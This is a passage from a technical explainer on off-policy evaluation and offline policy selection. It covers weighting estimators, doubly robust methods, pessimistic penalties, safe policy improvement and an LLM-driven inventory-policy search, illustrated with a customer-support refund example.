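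| 3 | Clear | Refund | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Unclear | Ask for statement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Unclear | Ask for statement | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 5.25, so the estimated success rate is 1.05, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1. If the customer in ticket 3 had written again, the estimate would be 0.25. Over many such logs the estimates would average to the true rate, but the company has only one log.

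Clipping limits the effect of large weights. One version replaces any weight above a limit M with M. With M = 2, the weight of 4 becomes 2 and the estimate falls to 0.65. Another version replaces any behaviour probability below a floor τ with τ. When results cannot be negative, clipping can only lower an estimate, and it lowers the estimates of unfamiliar policies most, so it acts as a conservative penalty. But it raises those estimates when results are losses written as negative numbers.

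*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, a doctoral thesis (Aouali, 2026), shows how strong this penalty can be. In one example, the success rates of 100 actions fall evenly from 0.10 for action 1 to 0.001 for action 100. The behaviour policy takes action 50 in 95% of cases and spreads the rest evenly over the other actions. For a policy that always takes action 1, the weight is 1,980 whenever that action occurs in the logs. Capping the weight at M = 100 lowers the policy's average estimate from 0.10 to about 0.005. Always taking action 50 is still estimated at its true rate of 0.051, so the method selects that policy, which is essentially the old one.

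Aouali counts this as a failure of clipping, but his log of 50,000 entries contains only about 25 trials of action 1, with two or three successes. That is little reason to abandon action 50. The stronger objection is that a fixed clipping limit would cause the same bias in a log a thousand times as long.

Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of entries:

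V̂ = (sum of w r) / (sum of w)

In the example, this gives 5.25 / 6.5 = 0.81. The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest logged results, but it has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. If one weight is much larger than the others, the estimate is close to that entry's result.

### Combining weights with a score model

The direct method ignores the weights. It averages the score model's predictions f̂ over the actions that the candidate would take in each logged situation:

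V̂_DM = average over logged situations of Σₐ π(a|s) f̂(s, a)

If a model fitted to other tickets predicts 0.5 for asking for a statement and 0.7 for a refund, the estimate is 0.60. This estimate is stable and needs no behaviour probabilities, but any error in the model's predictions for the candidate's actions directly affects it.

The doubly robust method uses the logged results to correct the model:

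V̂_DR = V̂_DM + average of w ( r − f̂(s, a) )

In the example, the correction is 0.24 and the estimate is 0.84. This estimate is unbiased if either the score model or the weights are correct (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025, *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*). If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of the two errors. When the recorded probabilities are 10% too low and the model's predictions are off by 0.10, the bias is only about 0.01.

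The model should not be fitted to the same log entries that are later used to correct it, because a flexible model could reproduce those results exactly and leave no errors to correct. The usual precaution is cross-fitting. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) divides the log into three parts and evaluates each part with a model fitted to the other two.

The estimates differ widely in how much they depend on the single refund:

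| Method | Estimate if the refund succeeded | Estimate if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Self-normalised | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Direct method | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Doubly robust | 0.84 | 0.04 |

The doubly robust estimate varies as widely as the plain weighted one, because one customer's decision to write again still counts four times. A score model removes only the variation it can predict. If the results were order values between 10 and 1,000 euros, and the customer's history predicted them well, the correction would involve much smaller numbers than the order values, and the estimate would be far steadier.

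### Actions that the log never contains

Weighting cannot recover the result of an action that never occurs in the log, because there is no entry to weight. Suppose a candidate closes the customer's account in 30% of tickets and its other actions succeed 80% of the time, but the old agent never closed an account. Inverse propensity weighting then gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 on average, as if every closure failed. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86. More logs from the old agent would not narrow this range, because they would look the same whether closures always failed or always succeeded.

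Self-normalised weighting gives about 0.80, because it treats closures as doing as well as the other actions. The direct and doubly robust methods add 0.3 times the score model's prediction for a closure. Tamano (2025) makes the same distinction in *DOLCE*: the bias of plain weighting depends on how often the candidate takes unsupported actions, and the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the model's errors for those actions. A simple warning sign is the average weight, which should be close to 1 but would be about 0.7 here.

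Such gaps are common because real systems follow fixed rules. Tamano's examples are clinical guidelines that exclude certain patients from a treatment and advertising systems that show some advertisements only when set criteria are met. His method, DOLCE, handles these gaps by using earlier situations. Suppose a guideline forbids a drug when a patient's blood pressure is low today. Some patients who had the same reading as this patient last month have normal pressure today, so the log includes people with that earlier reading who received the drug. DOLCE computes the weights from last month's reading and uses a score model for the rest.

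The estimate is unbiased if, for a given earlier reading and treatment, the score model's error does not depend on today's reading. Tamano reports large improvements in his experiments, especially when many people fall outside the log's support. But the log has no results for the drug at low pressure, so it cannot be used to confirm the condition for those patients. DOLCE assumes that the condition holds, and a clinician would have to judge whether that is reasonable.

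### Why long sequences defeat weighting

Weighting can also fail when the log contains every action many times. For a policy that acts repeatedly, the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps, and the candidate takes one of them about 72.4% of the time. Each step's weight is then either 1.45 or 0.55. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is 1.2. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight of a whole run is

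1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100

Dividing the number of logged runs by this average gives a standard approximation of how many runs of the candidate itself would be equally informative. By this measure, 10,000 logged runs are about as informative as one run of the candidate.

A typical logged run has a weight of about 0.004, while the largest possible weight is about 100 million. Runs typical of the candidate have weights of around 150, so clipping at 10 would remove most of the estimate. Self-normalising would keep the estimate in range but leave it dependent on a handful of runs. When rewards arrive along the way, an analyst can weight each one using only the actions taken before it. The average squared weight for a reward at step 10 is then 6.2. This doesn't help with a support agent whose only result comes at the end of the conversation.

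Fitted-Q evaluation, the series of regressions from the last section, avoids these products. For a candidate that acts over 50 steps, it starts with every value at zero and runs 50 rounds of regression. The estimate is the average of Q over the logged starting situations and the actions the candidate would take there.

The method needs the candidate's probabilities but not the behaviour policy's. It can also combine pieces of different runs. If many routes pass through the same situation, the log needs enough examples of each step in the candidate's route, but it does not have to contain the whole route in a single run.

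The drawback is that the estimate depends on the model at every step. If each of the 50 regressions overestimates its target by 0.01, the final estimate is too high by 0.5. Even with an unlimited log, such errors can persist if the model is too simple to represent the targets. If the situation field must hold the whole conversation so far, as it may for a support agent, hardly any two runs share a situation.

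### Turning an estimate into a cautious choice

Choosing the policy with the highest weighted estimate brings back the optimizer's curse, because unfamiliar policies have the noisiest estimates. Swaminathan and Joachims's method, counterfactual risk minimisation, therefore subtracts a variance penalty. Stated in terms of rewards, it chooses the policy that maximises

V̂(π) − λ √( sample variance of w r / n )

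where V̂ uses clipped weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate.

In the five-ticket log, without clipping, the candidate's estimate is 1.05 with a standard error of 0.76. The old policy's estimate is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.24, since all its weights are 1. At λ = 0.5 the candidate is chosen because it scores 0.67 and the old policy scores 0.48. At λ = 1 the old policy is chosen, with 0.36 against 0.29. The choice switches from the candidate to the old policy at a λ of about 0.87.

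The sample variance can be misleading in a small log. If the refund in ticket 3 had failed, the candidate's standard error would fall to 0.19, although the log would contain no more information about refunds. This does little harm here, because the estimate falls too. It would be a serious problem if losses were written as negative numbers, because a policy that avoided every logged action would have an estimate of zero, the best possible value, with zero variance. The results should therefore be scaled so that the worst is zero.

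A margin that is valid for one policy chosen in advance is also invalid for a policy selected by a search. The Hoeffding margins handled this by counting the candidates, but a learner that adjusts a policy's parameters chooses from infinitely many. Swaminathan and Joachims's theory includes a term for the size of the policy class. Aouali describes this term as intractable, and the practical objective drops it, so λ becomes a setting to tune.

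Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, derive a margin that holds for all policies in a class at once. Their method starts from a doubly robust estimate and subtracts a margin proportional to

(complexity of the policy class) × √( estimated variance of the estimate )

Complexity here means the Natarajan dimension of the policy class. This is the largest number of situations that can each be assigned two different actions so that, for every way of picking one of the two in each situation, some policy in the class makes exactly those picks.

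The margin generalises the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance of the data where Hoeffding's inequality uses their range. For weighted results, the range can be much larger than the standard deviation. If the old agent refunded with probability 0.001 and the candidate always refunds, the weights are either 0 or 1,000. With a success rate of 0.9, the standard deviation of the weighted results is only about 30. In a large log, Hoeffding's margin would be about 17 times as wide as the main term of Bernstein's. The new version also allows unbounded weights and entries that depend on earlier ones, whereas the usual Bernstein inequality requires bounded, independent data.

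Earlier guarantees for policy learning assumed uniform overlap, where the behaviour policy takes every action with at least some fixed probability in every situation. Jin, Ren and colleagues need this only for the actions of the best policy in the class. Under this weaker condition, regret falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of log entries. The weaker condition is enough because, in the three-line argument for lower confidence bounds, only the comparison policy's margin matters. They also prove that no method can improve on the general rate in the worst case.

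The weaker condition suits logs from trials that adjust their assignments as results come in. For example, a trial that gradually stops assigning a poor treatment violates uniform overlap, but it may still provide plenty of data on the best one. The method requires the recorded probabilities but no assumption about how results depend on the situation and action.

Jin, Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on 33 real datasets, and report that pessimism improved the learned policies. In practice, they depart from the theorem by optimising the objective approximately, because it has many local peaks, and by using cross-validation on the log to choose the size of the penalty.

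### Smoothed weights and PAC-Bayesian penalties

Clipping with a floor treats all sufficiently rare actions alike. With τ = 0.05, an action that the old policy took once in 1,000 cases gets the same treatment as one that it took once in 50. Aouali replaces the floor with exponential smoothing:

w = π(a|s) / β(a|s)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary weighting, and smaller values reduce the variance but lower the estimates of rare actions.

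The refund example from the last section shows the effect. Refunds were given in 5% of tickets, and the mean results were 0.9 for a refund and 0.6 for a statement. With unlimited data and a fixed α, the smoothed estimate favours the refund only if α is above about 0.86. Aouali's experiments set α to 1 − n^(−1/4), which passes that threshold at about 2,800 tickets. The Hoeffding rule switched to the refund at about 290 tickets.

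Aouali combines these weights with a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee for randomised predictors. It treats a policy as a probability distribution Q over fixed rules, so that the policy's probability of an action is the share of rules that choose it. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes another distribution P, often one that reproduces the behaviour policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for every Q:

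|V − V̂| ≤ √( (D + ln(4√n/δ)) / 2n ) + B + (D + ln(4/δ)) / (nλ) + (λ/2) S

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. S is roughly the average squared weight, and λ is a positive number that balances two of the terms. B limits the bias from smoothing and equals

1 − average of β(a|s)^(1−α) over the candidate's actions

For a candidate that takes only actions with a behaviour probability of 0.05, B is 0.16 at α = 0.94. The learner maximises V̂ minus the whole right-hand side. Earlier bounds for clipped weights grew without limit as the floor approached zero, but this one also covers ordinary weighting, provided S stays bounded.

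Aouali tested the penalty on logs made from four image-classification datasets. Each action is a guess at an image's label, and the result is 1 if the guess is right. The behaviour policies ranged from random guessing to good classifiers. His method learned better policies than earlier PAC-Bayesian methods for most behaviour policies, but not when the behaviour policy guessed uniformly at random. In a separate comparison, he used the same clipped weights for every method and changed only the penalty. His penalty again did best unless the behaviour policy was close to uniform, so the smoothing alone does not explain the improvement.

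An α of about 0.7 worked best when the old policy was poor or average, and values near 1 also worked well when it was good. One can choose α from the log by minimising the sum of the bias and variance terms in Aouali's bound, and this gave results close to those of the best fixed value.

### Evidence from large action spaces

The same thesis contains two arguments against relying on pessimistic estimates. One is that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean is optimal if the prior correctly describes how problems arise and the user wants the best average result over those problems. The posterior mean is the action's expected result given the log, so adding a penalty cannot improve the average result. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse follows the same logic. Aouali notes that his theory also assumes a correct prior.

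The other argument is experimental. Aouali compared learning methods on recommendation data from MovieLens, Twitch and GoodReads, with about 60,000, 200,000 and 1 million possible actions. A simple method called clipped local policy improvement learned better policies than objectives based on weighted value estimates, including doubly robust estimation, exponential smoothing and four methods designed for large action spaces. It has no separate pessimistic penalty and maximises

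average of ( r / max(β(a|s), τ) ) × log π(a|s)

This is imitation of the log, with more weight on actions that succeeded and on those that the old policy took rarely.

The logarithm makes training much easier. A softmax policy gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If an action has a probability of one in a million, a small increase in its score raises that probability by only about a millionth of the increase. Training on a weighted estimate therefore barely raises the score, however good the action looks. The logarithm of the probability, however, rises by almost the full increase in the score. For policies whose scores are linear in the parameters, the logarithmic objective has no local peaks below the highest one. Weighted estimates can have a number of local peaks that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

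Two of Aouali's comparisons support this explanation. The methods OffCEM and POTEC have the same ideal policy, but POTEC learns only which group of actions to choose and uses a score model to choose within the group. POTEC consistently did better than OffCEM. Ordinary weighting also became much more stable when the policy could choose only among logged actions.

These results are weaker evidence against pessimism itself. The comparison varied the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, not the strength of a penalty, so it measures how easily each objective trains. The winning method is also cautious, because it learns only from logged actions and clips the weights of rare ones. Aouali himself successfully trained weighted objectives with a penalty on smaller problems, such as the image tasks above.

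The method has a further drawback when there are few actions. With unlimited data and no clipping, its policy takes each action with probability proportional to the action's mean result. In the refund example, it would refund 60% of tickets and average 0.78, although refunding every ticket would average 0.90. Adding 1 to every result would lower the share of refunds to 54%, even though the difference between the actions' mean results would stay the same. The objective also does not estimate a policy's value, so, as Aouali points out, it cannot be used to evaluate a policy or to choose among finished ones.

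### Choosing an estimator from the log

The five-ticket log gave estimates from 0.60 to 1.05, so a user has to decide which method to trust. Cief and colleagues adapt cross-validation to this choice. For a given candidate policy, their procedure works as follows:

1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. Apply each estimator to one part.
3. Apply an unbiased reference estimator, such as inverse propensity weighting or the doubly robust method, to the other part.
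4. Record the squared difference between the two estimates.
5. Repeat this for ten random splits, and choose the estimator with the lowest average difference plus one standard deviation.

The standard deviation serves as a pessimistic penalty on estimators, making it less likely that one is chosen by luck. The sizes of the two parts depend on the variances, so the noisier estimator gets more data. The chosen estimator is then run on the whole log.

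Cief and colleagues tested the procedure on logs made from nine classification datasets. It chose among inverse propensity weighting, the direct method and the doubly robust method, avoided the worst of them, and had a lower average error than two earlier selection methods. One of these, SLOPE, requires the user to order the estimators so that bias rises as variance falls, which may be impossible for unrelated estimators. The other, PAS-IF, comes from *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* and splits the log to imitate the difference between the behaviour policy and the candidate.

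They also used cross-validation to tune seven estimators with adjustable settings, such as a clipping limit. Settings recommended by theory generally did best where they existed, and cross-validation often matched them. Unlike those settings, cross-validation can also be used for estimators with no such theory.

More random splits cannot correct an unrepresentative log. If the only logged refund succeeded by luck, that success affects every reference estimate that includes it. Cief and colleagues' error bound has a separate term for this problem, and that term shrinks only as the log grows. The reference estimator must also be unbiased, but no estimator is unbiased if the candidate takes actions that never occur in the log. They found that a biased reference tends to favour estimators with a similar bias. For the candidate that closes accounts, estimators that count closures as failures would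 score better against a weighted reference, which does the same.

The procedure selects an estimator for one policy at a time. Cief and colleagues leave policy learning to future work because it would require settings that suit every policy the learner might consider. They warn that tuning for the worst case could make the choice too conservative.

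## Choosing among trained policies and deciding whether to replace the one in use

Users of every conservative method have to choose how strong to make the penalty. If it is too weak, inflated estimates still determine the choice of policy, and if it is too strong, the new policy hardly differs from the old one. Training a policy at each of several strengths and running them all to find the best requires the live tests that the method was meant to avoid.

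Researchers often test trained policies live anyway. Liu and colleagues give conservative Q-learning as an example. Its developers started from algorithms already tuned for the same environments, then chose the size of the training steps by running the trained policies. Even researchers whose methods had few settings to tune used live results to choose them.

### Why a policy's own training cannot set the penalty

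The refund example shows why the value estimates from training don't help in choosing among policies trained with different penalties. Without a penalty, the highest estimate is 0.90, for an immediate refund. With α = 0.1, the highest is 0.64, for asking for a bank statement. Comparing the two policies by these estimates would lead someone to choose α = 0, whether the refund's 0.90 came from ten trials or a thousand. A stronger penalty generally lowers the estimates, so the comparison is biased toward weak penalties.

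A separate evaluation with margins works better. The Hoeffding lower bound was higher for the statement in the log of 200 tickets and higher for the refund in the log of 20,000. The company should therefore keep the policy trained with the penalty in the first case and the one trained without it in the second, and it doesn't need a live test to decide.

This works because the example has only one step and the old agent chose at random. For policies that act over many steps, evaluation usually relies on fitted Q evaluation, which needs a neural network with its own settings. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a chicken-and-egg situation, because the evaluator must be tuned before the policy. Another option is to fix the penalty's strength in advance for a whole class of tasks, as conservative objective models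 do with τ, but there is no way to confirm from a log that the value suits a new task.

### How well logs rank trained policies

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested offline ranking on ten simulated tasks. They ranged from simple control problems to a robot arm that puts a block in a box and a humanoid body that sees through its own camera. For each task, the paper trained 256 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and training times:

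- 64 policies imitated the logged actions.
- 128 used critic regularised regression, which also imitates the log but gives more weight to actions with high value estimates.
- 64 used D4PG, which pursues high value estimates with nothing to keep it near the log.

The paper then ranked the policies in two ways. The first used each policy's training critic, the value model learned alongside it. The second used a new critic, trained on the same log with fitted Q evaluation while the policy stayed frozen. The paper ran every policy for 100 episodes to find the true order.

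The critics learned during training overestimated the policies' values on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, their estimates were highest for D4PG's policies, which were actually the worst. Refitting the critics with the policies frozen reduced the overestimates considerably, probably because a frozen policy cannot keep moving toward its critic's mistakes.

For the two imitative algorithms, the rank correlation between refitted estimates and true values was above 0.9 on most tasks (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). The regret from running the five highest-ranked policies and keeping the best was often close to zero for these algorithms. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the rank correlation stayed low even after refitting, and so did the correlation across all 256 policies.

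Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies on Atari games with conservative Q-learning, varying only the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. They then estimated each policy's score using fitted Q evaluation on five different logs. The estimates correlated poorly with the true scores.

These results are probably compatible. The good rankings were of policies that stayed close to the logged actions, where the log supports the evaluation. A user who tries a range of penalty strengths deliberately includes some policies that stray further. The estimates for those policies are the least reliable, but the user needs them to tell whether the penalty is too weak.

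### A tournament between value functions

Another approach is to check each policy's value function against the log, without fitting a new function. The best policy's correct value function satisfies a version of the Bellman equation in which the next action is always the one with the highest value. A function's Bellman error is the amount by which it violates this equation. Averaging the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′) over single log entries gives a misleading estimate of this error when the next situation is random.

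Suppose a conversation has two steps, and after the first the customer either has a receipt or does not, with equal probability. With a receipt, the result is always 1, and without one it is always 0. Take γ = 1 and compare the correct value function with one that flattens the differences:

| Value function | First step | Receipt | No receipt | Average squared gap, single entries | Average squared gap after grouping |
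|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Flattened | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.031 |

The flattened function has a smaller gap than the correct one when measured on single entries. The correct function predicts 0.50 at the first step, but each conversation then continues to a situation worth 0 or 1, so the gap is always 0.50. This gap comes only from chance in how the conversation continues, and it is smaller for a function whose predictions vary less.

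Zhang and Jiang remove the chance part by averaging. They build on a theoretical method by Xie and Jiang called the batch value-function tournament, which compares the candidates in pairs:

1. Round the values that two functions give to each log entry.
2. Put entries in the same group if neither function distinguishes between them.
3. Within each group, average r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and compare this average with the function's own value.
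4. Give each function its worst error over all its opponents, and choose the function with the lowest.

In the example, all first steps form one group. The correct function's average over that group is 0.50, as it should be, so its error is zero.

Coarse rounding puts different situations in the same group, while very fine rounding leaves each entry alone in its group and brings back the single-entry error. Zhang and Jiang try several levels of rounding and keep the one with the lowest error, so the user has nothing to tune. On five Atari games, the tournament ranked policies about as well with 50,000 logged steps as fitted Q evaluation did with a million.

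The simpler rule of choosing the function with the highest average value sometimes worked well but failed badly on other tasks. Results on Atari were similar when the candidates were trained with conservative Q-learning, so pessimism in training did not make picking the highest estimate a reliable way to choose.

The tournament needs at least one candidate with a nearly correct value function. This was a problem on simulated robots with continuous actions, where the training critics were so poor that no method without settings to tune consistently beat a random ranking. Zhang and Jiang therefore ran fitted Q evaluation on every policy with several network settings, then used a version of the tournament to choose among the estimates. This approach matched or beat the best single setting. It partly solves the chicken-and-egg problem, though fitted Q evaluation again required a million logged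 steps.

The method has no penalty for poor coverage. Zhang and Jiang expect it to need one when coverage is seriously lacking, but they note that adding one is difficult because the groups change with each pair of functions, so the same situation may have plenty of data in one comparison and almost none in another.

### When selection is as hard as evaluation

Choosing the best policy seems easier than estimating every policy's value, because only the order matters. Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case it is not. Suppose someone had a selection method that needed little data. They could use it to evaluate any policy π as follows:

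1. Add a new first step to the task, with two actions. One ends the run with a known reward r, and the other starts the original task.
2. Ask the selection method to choose between a policy that takes the reward and a policy that starts the task and then follows π.
3. If it chooses the reward, π is worth less than about r. Otherwise, π is worth more.
4. Move r to the middle of the remaining range and repeat.

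If values lie between 0 and 1, seven questions narrow π's value to a range of less than 0.01. All seven can use the same log, because the new first step is fully known. So if estimating a policy's value requires a huge log, selecting a policy reliably does too.

Choosing a good policy may require a very large log. Liu and colleagues show that some tasks with A actions and H steps require on the order of A^(H−1) / ε² logged runs to choose a policy within ε of the best. For two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 51,000 runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Increasing the number of steps to twenty raises it to about 52 million.

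These are worst cases, and selection can be much easier. If all candidates are equally good, any choice is right. Fitted Q evaluation also needs far less data if the log covers every candidate and the network can represent the values. Pessimism cannot relax the coverage requirement here, because neural networks lack valid error margins.

Selection by Bellman error has a different set of conditions. If C is the largest coverage ratio for any candidate or for the best possible policy, Liu and colleagues bound the regret by

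2H √( C (ε_sub + ε_est) )

Here ε_sub is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates, and ε_est is the error in estimating it. More data reduces only ε_est. With ten steps that each earn at most 1, the maximum total is 10. If C = 4 and ε_sub = 0.0025, the bound is 2 even with unlimited data. The method can also reject a perfect policy, because a value function that is 100 times too large everywhere still ranks all actions correctly but has a very large Bellman error.

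Liu and colleagues use a method called identifiable Bellman error selection, which fits a second model to predict the Bellman error of each candidate's value function. The regression targets stay fixed during fitting, so ordinary held-out error can be used to select the model's size. This is a practical advantage over fitted Q evaluation, where the targets change every round.

On two small control problems, Liu and colleagues' method often needed less data than fitted Q evaluation. When fitted Q evaluation failed, it was often because it had greatly overestimated one candidate. Using fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and the Bellman error to choose among them worked consistently well. The tournament did about as well on these problems as the single-entry error, although Zhang and Jiang had found it much better. Liu and colleagues attributed this to rounding too finely.

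They then tested logs whose coverage they did not control, using a million steps from each of the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They trained policies with conservative Q-learning on half the data and used the other half to choose among them. Neither their own method nor fitted Q evaluation consistently beat choosing at random. On Breakout, their method favoured policies from early in training, probably because those policies' value estimates were still small, which made their Bellman errors small too.

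### Repeating the split

Holding back part of the log for selection creates another problem when the log is small. Suppose only four of 200 logged runs ended well. If the log is split at random into equal halves for training and validation, there is a 12% chance that all four land in the same half. Then either the training half has no successful runs to learn from, or the validation half has none that could reveal a good policy's advantage.

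In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues propose repeatedly splitting the log into random halves. For each split, they train every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and estimate the resulting policy's value on the other. They then train a final policy on the whole log, using the combination with the highest average estimate. They also construct tasks where a single split has a substantial chance of selecting a poor combination, while averaging over many splits almost always selects the best.

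The table shows the true average returns of the final policies on some of their simulated tasks (higher is better):

| Task | Two-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis treatment with hidden information, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
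| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot arms moving an object, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper robot, medium and expert runs | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

Five-fold cross-validation did badly on the sepsis tasks because each validation set contained only a fifth of the log. A single split did worst in the 1,000-patient task. In 500 simulations by Nie and colleagues with 540 combinations, a single split chose good and bad combinations almost equally often. With 5,000 patients, the advantage of repeated splits was much smaller.

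They also tried a pessimistic rule on the 1,000-patient task. They trained every policy on one half of the log, resampled the other half, used for validation, many times, and ranked the policies by a lower bound on their estimates. The rule selected poor policies, perhaps because the bound was too cautious. Resampling the validation half also does not measure how much a policy would change with different training data.

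Repeated splitting can set the strength of a penalty, but with a slight bias. Each trial policy learns from only half of the log. A smaller log calls for a stronger penalty, so the selected strength may be too cautious for the final policy.

### Ranking for the purpose at hand

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, found another case where lower bounds ranked policies badly. Their method, BayesDICE, estimates a range of plausible values for each policy. It starts from the ratio used in the coverage coefficient, d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a), for each situation and action. Multiplying each logged reward by its ratio and averaging gives the policy's value per step. Unlike the weight of a whole run, the ratio is not a product of probabilities over many steps.

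The ratios must be consistent with how situations follow one another in the log. Many sets of ratios are plausible when the log is limited, so BayesDICE learns a probability distribution over them. Each draw from this distribution gives one possible value for every policy. The user chooses how to score a ranking, for example by the value of the best policy among the top three. The method selects the ranking with the best average score over many draws.

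In tests on a two-armed bandit and a simulated robot arm, choosing a ranking of policies to suit its intended use did better than ranking them by the mean or by a confidence bound. Ranking by the lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by the mean or the upper bound.

Uncertainty about a configuration is an advantage when a live test will follow, because the support company can discard the configuration if it turns out badly. Suppose the company can test two of its three configurations live and keep the better one. With a prior success rate of 0.60 given the weight of 50 runs, the estimated success rates were 0.68 for B, 0.65 for C and 0.62 for A. Ranking by a lower bound would select B and A, because C has so few runs. But A is very unlikely to beat B, while C has about a one-in-three chance. If the live tests reveal the true rates, the company can expect a success rate of about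 0.695 from testing B and C, compared with 0.680 from testing B and A.

### Replacing the policy in use

When no test will follow, the company has to decide whether to replace its current policy on the evidence of the log alone. The usual conservative procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the value of the policy in use from its own results.
2. Choose one candidate, using only part of the log.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the rest of the log.
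4. Replace the policy in use only if this bound exceeds its value. Otherwise keep it.

If the candidate is no better than the policy in use, the chance of mistakenly replacing the policy in use is at most δ. When the value of the policy in use is uncertain, the candidate's lower bound should exceed an upper bound on that value, or the company should calculate a bound on the difference between the two policies' values.

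Suppose A is in use and its success rate is known to be 0.62. B is the only candidate, and its 200 runs played no part in selecting it. With δ = 0.05, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) = 0.087

so B's lower bound is 0.61 and the company keeps A. The earlier rule, which picks the highest lower bound, chose B because it also subtracted a margin from A. With the same success rate, B would need about 235 runs to replace A. If B's true rate is 0.70, it takes about 510 runs for it to have a 90% chance of passing the test. Until then, the company will often turn down a real improvement.

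High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015, applies this procedure to candidates that have never run. It searches for a candidate on one part of the log and uses importance weights on the rest to compute a lower bound on its value. If the bound is too low, the method returns no new policy. The bound can come from an inequality like Hoeffding's, from Student's t-test or from resampling the log. The last two usually give narrower margins but are only approximate in small logs. Long runs remain a problem, and the 50-step candidate in the previous section could not pass a reliable test even with 10,000 logged runs.

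The procedure also conflicts with training on the whole log. Nie and colleagues point out that they have no reliable estimate of their final policy's value because they trained it on all the data. An organisation that needs a bound on the policy's value must hold back part of the log throughout and train on less data.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, decides separately for each action whether the new policy may depart from the old one. If the log contains too few examples of an action in a given situation, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. It can redistribute the remaining probability. Suppose the old agent asked for a statement in 80% of a certain kind of ticket, passed 15% to a person and refunded 5%. If the log has 1,000 such tickets and the threshold is 100 examples, refunds stay at 5% because there are only 50 of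 them. The new policy can give the remaining 95% to whichever of the other two actions did better.

The threshold is again a penalty strength that someone has to choose. Setting it too high does little harm, because the new policy then stays closer to the old one. But the method cannot identify refunds as better until the log contains 100 of them, which takes 2,000 tickets at the old rate.

Some policies must also satisfy constraints, such as a limit on harmful mistakes. Seldonian algorithms test each constraint on held-out data and return no new policy if any test fails. For example, a candidate needs about 150 runs without a harmful mistake to show with 95% confidence that such mistakes occur in less than 2% of runs. Adding constraints makes a good candidate more likely to fail, but it does not require stricter tests, because a candidate that violates a constraint must still pass the test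 for that constraint to be accepted.

### InvEvolve and replay

*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a replacement rule to ordering policies for shops and warehouses. A language model writes the candidates as short programs that decide how much to order each day. Customers' demand does not depend on the ordering policy in this setting, so one can calculate what any policy would have cost on past demand, even if the log doesn't contain that policy's actions. The log does need to record demand as well as sales, because sales figures leave out customers who found the item out of stock.

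At the start of each period, a manager names a reference policy from a set of standard ones. The system then compares each candidate with it on the same demand records, so differences in demand affect both policies alike. The average saving has a margin of

B √( 2 ln(2N/δ) / m )

where m is the number of demand records, B is the largest possible saving or loss on one record, and N is the maximum number of comparisons. A further allowance ξ covers the possibility that future demand differs from the past. The system considers a candidate safe if its average saving minus the margin is at least ξ.

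The language model writes candidates one at a time and is given the results of earlier ones. A new candidate becomes the champion if it is safe and beats the previous champion by a set amount after accounting for the margin and allowance. When the search ends, the system deploys the safe policy with the highest upper bound on its saving. It therefore uses pessimistic estimates to decide which policies are eligible and optimistic ones to choose among them. If no other policy is safe, it deploys the reference policy.

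If the margins and ξ are valid, a deployed policy is no worse than the reference, with high probability. Huang and colleagues also show that a search of J rounds finds a new champion with probability at least

1 − δ − (1 − q)^J

where q is the minimum chance that each round produces a candidate good enough to pass. With q = 0.05, 60 rounds and δ = 0.05, this is about 90%. In practice nobody knows q, and it is zero if no such policy exists.

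The margins can be very wide. With five standard policies, one previously deployed policy and 60 rounds, there can be 125 comparisons. For δ = 0.05 and 100 demand records, the margin is 0.41 × B, or 41% of the largest possible saving. Reducing it to 5% takes about 6,800 records. Huang and colleagues therefore used an adjusted margin for short histories and a practical estimate of ξ in their experiments, so the results do not test the guarantee in its strict form.

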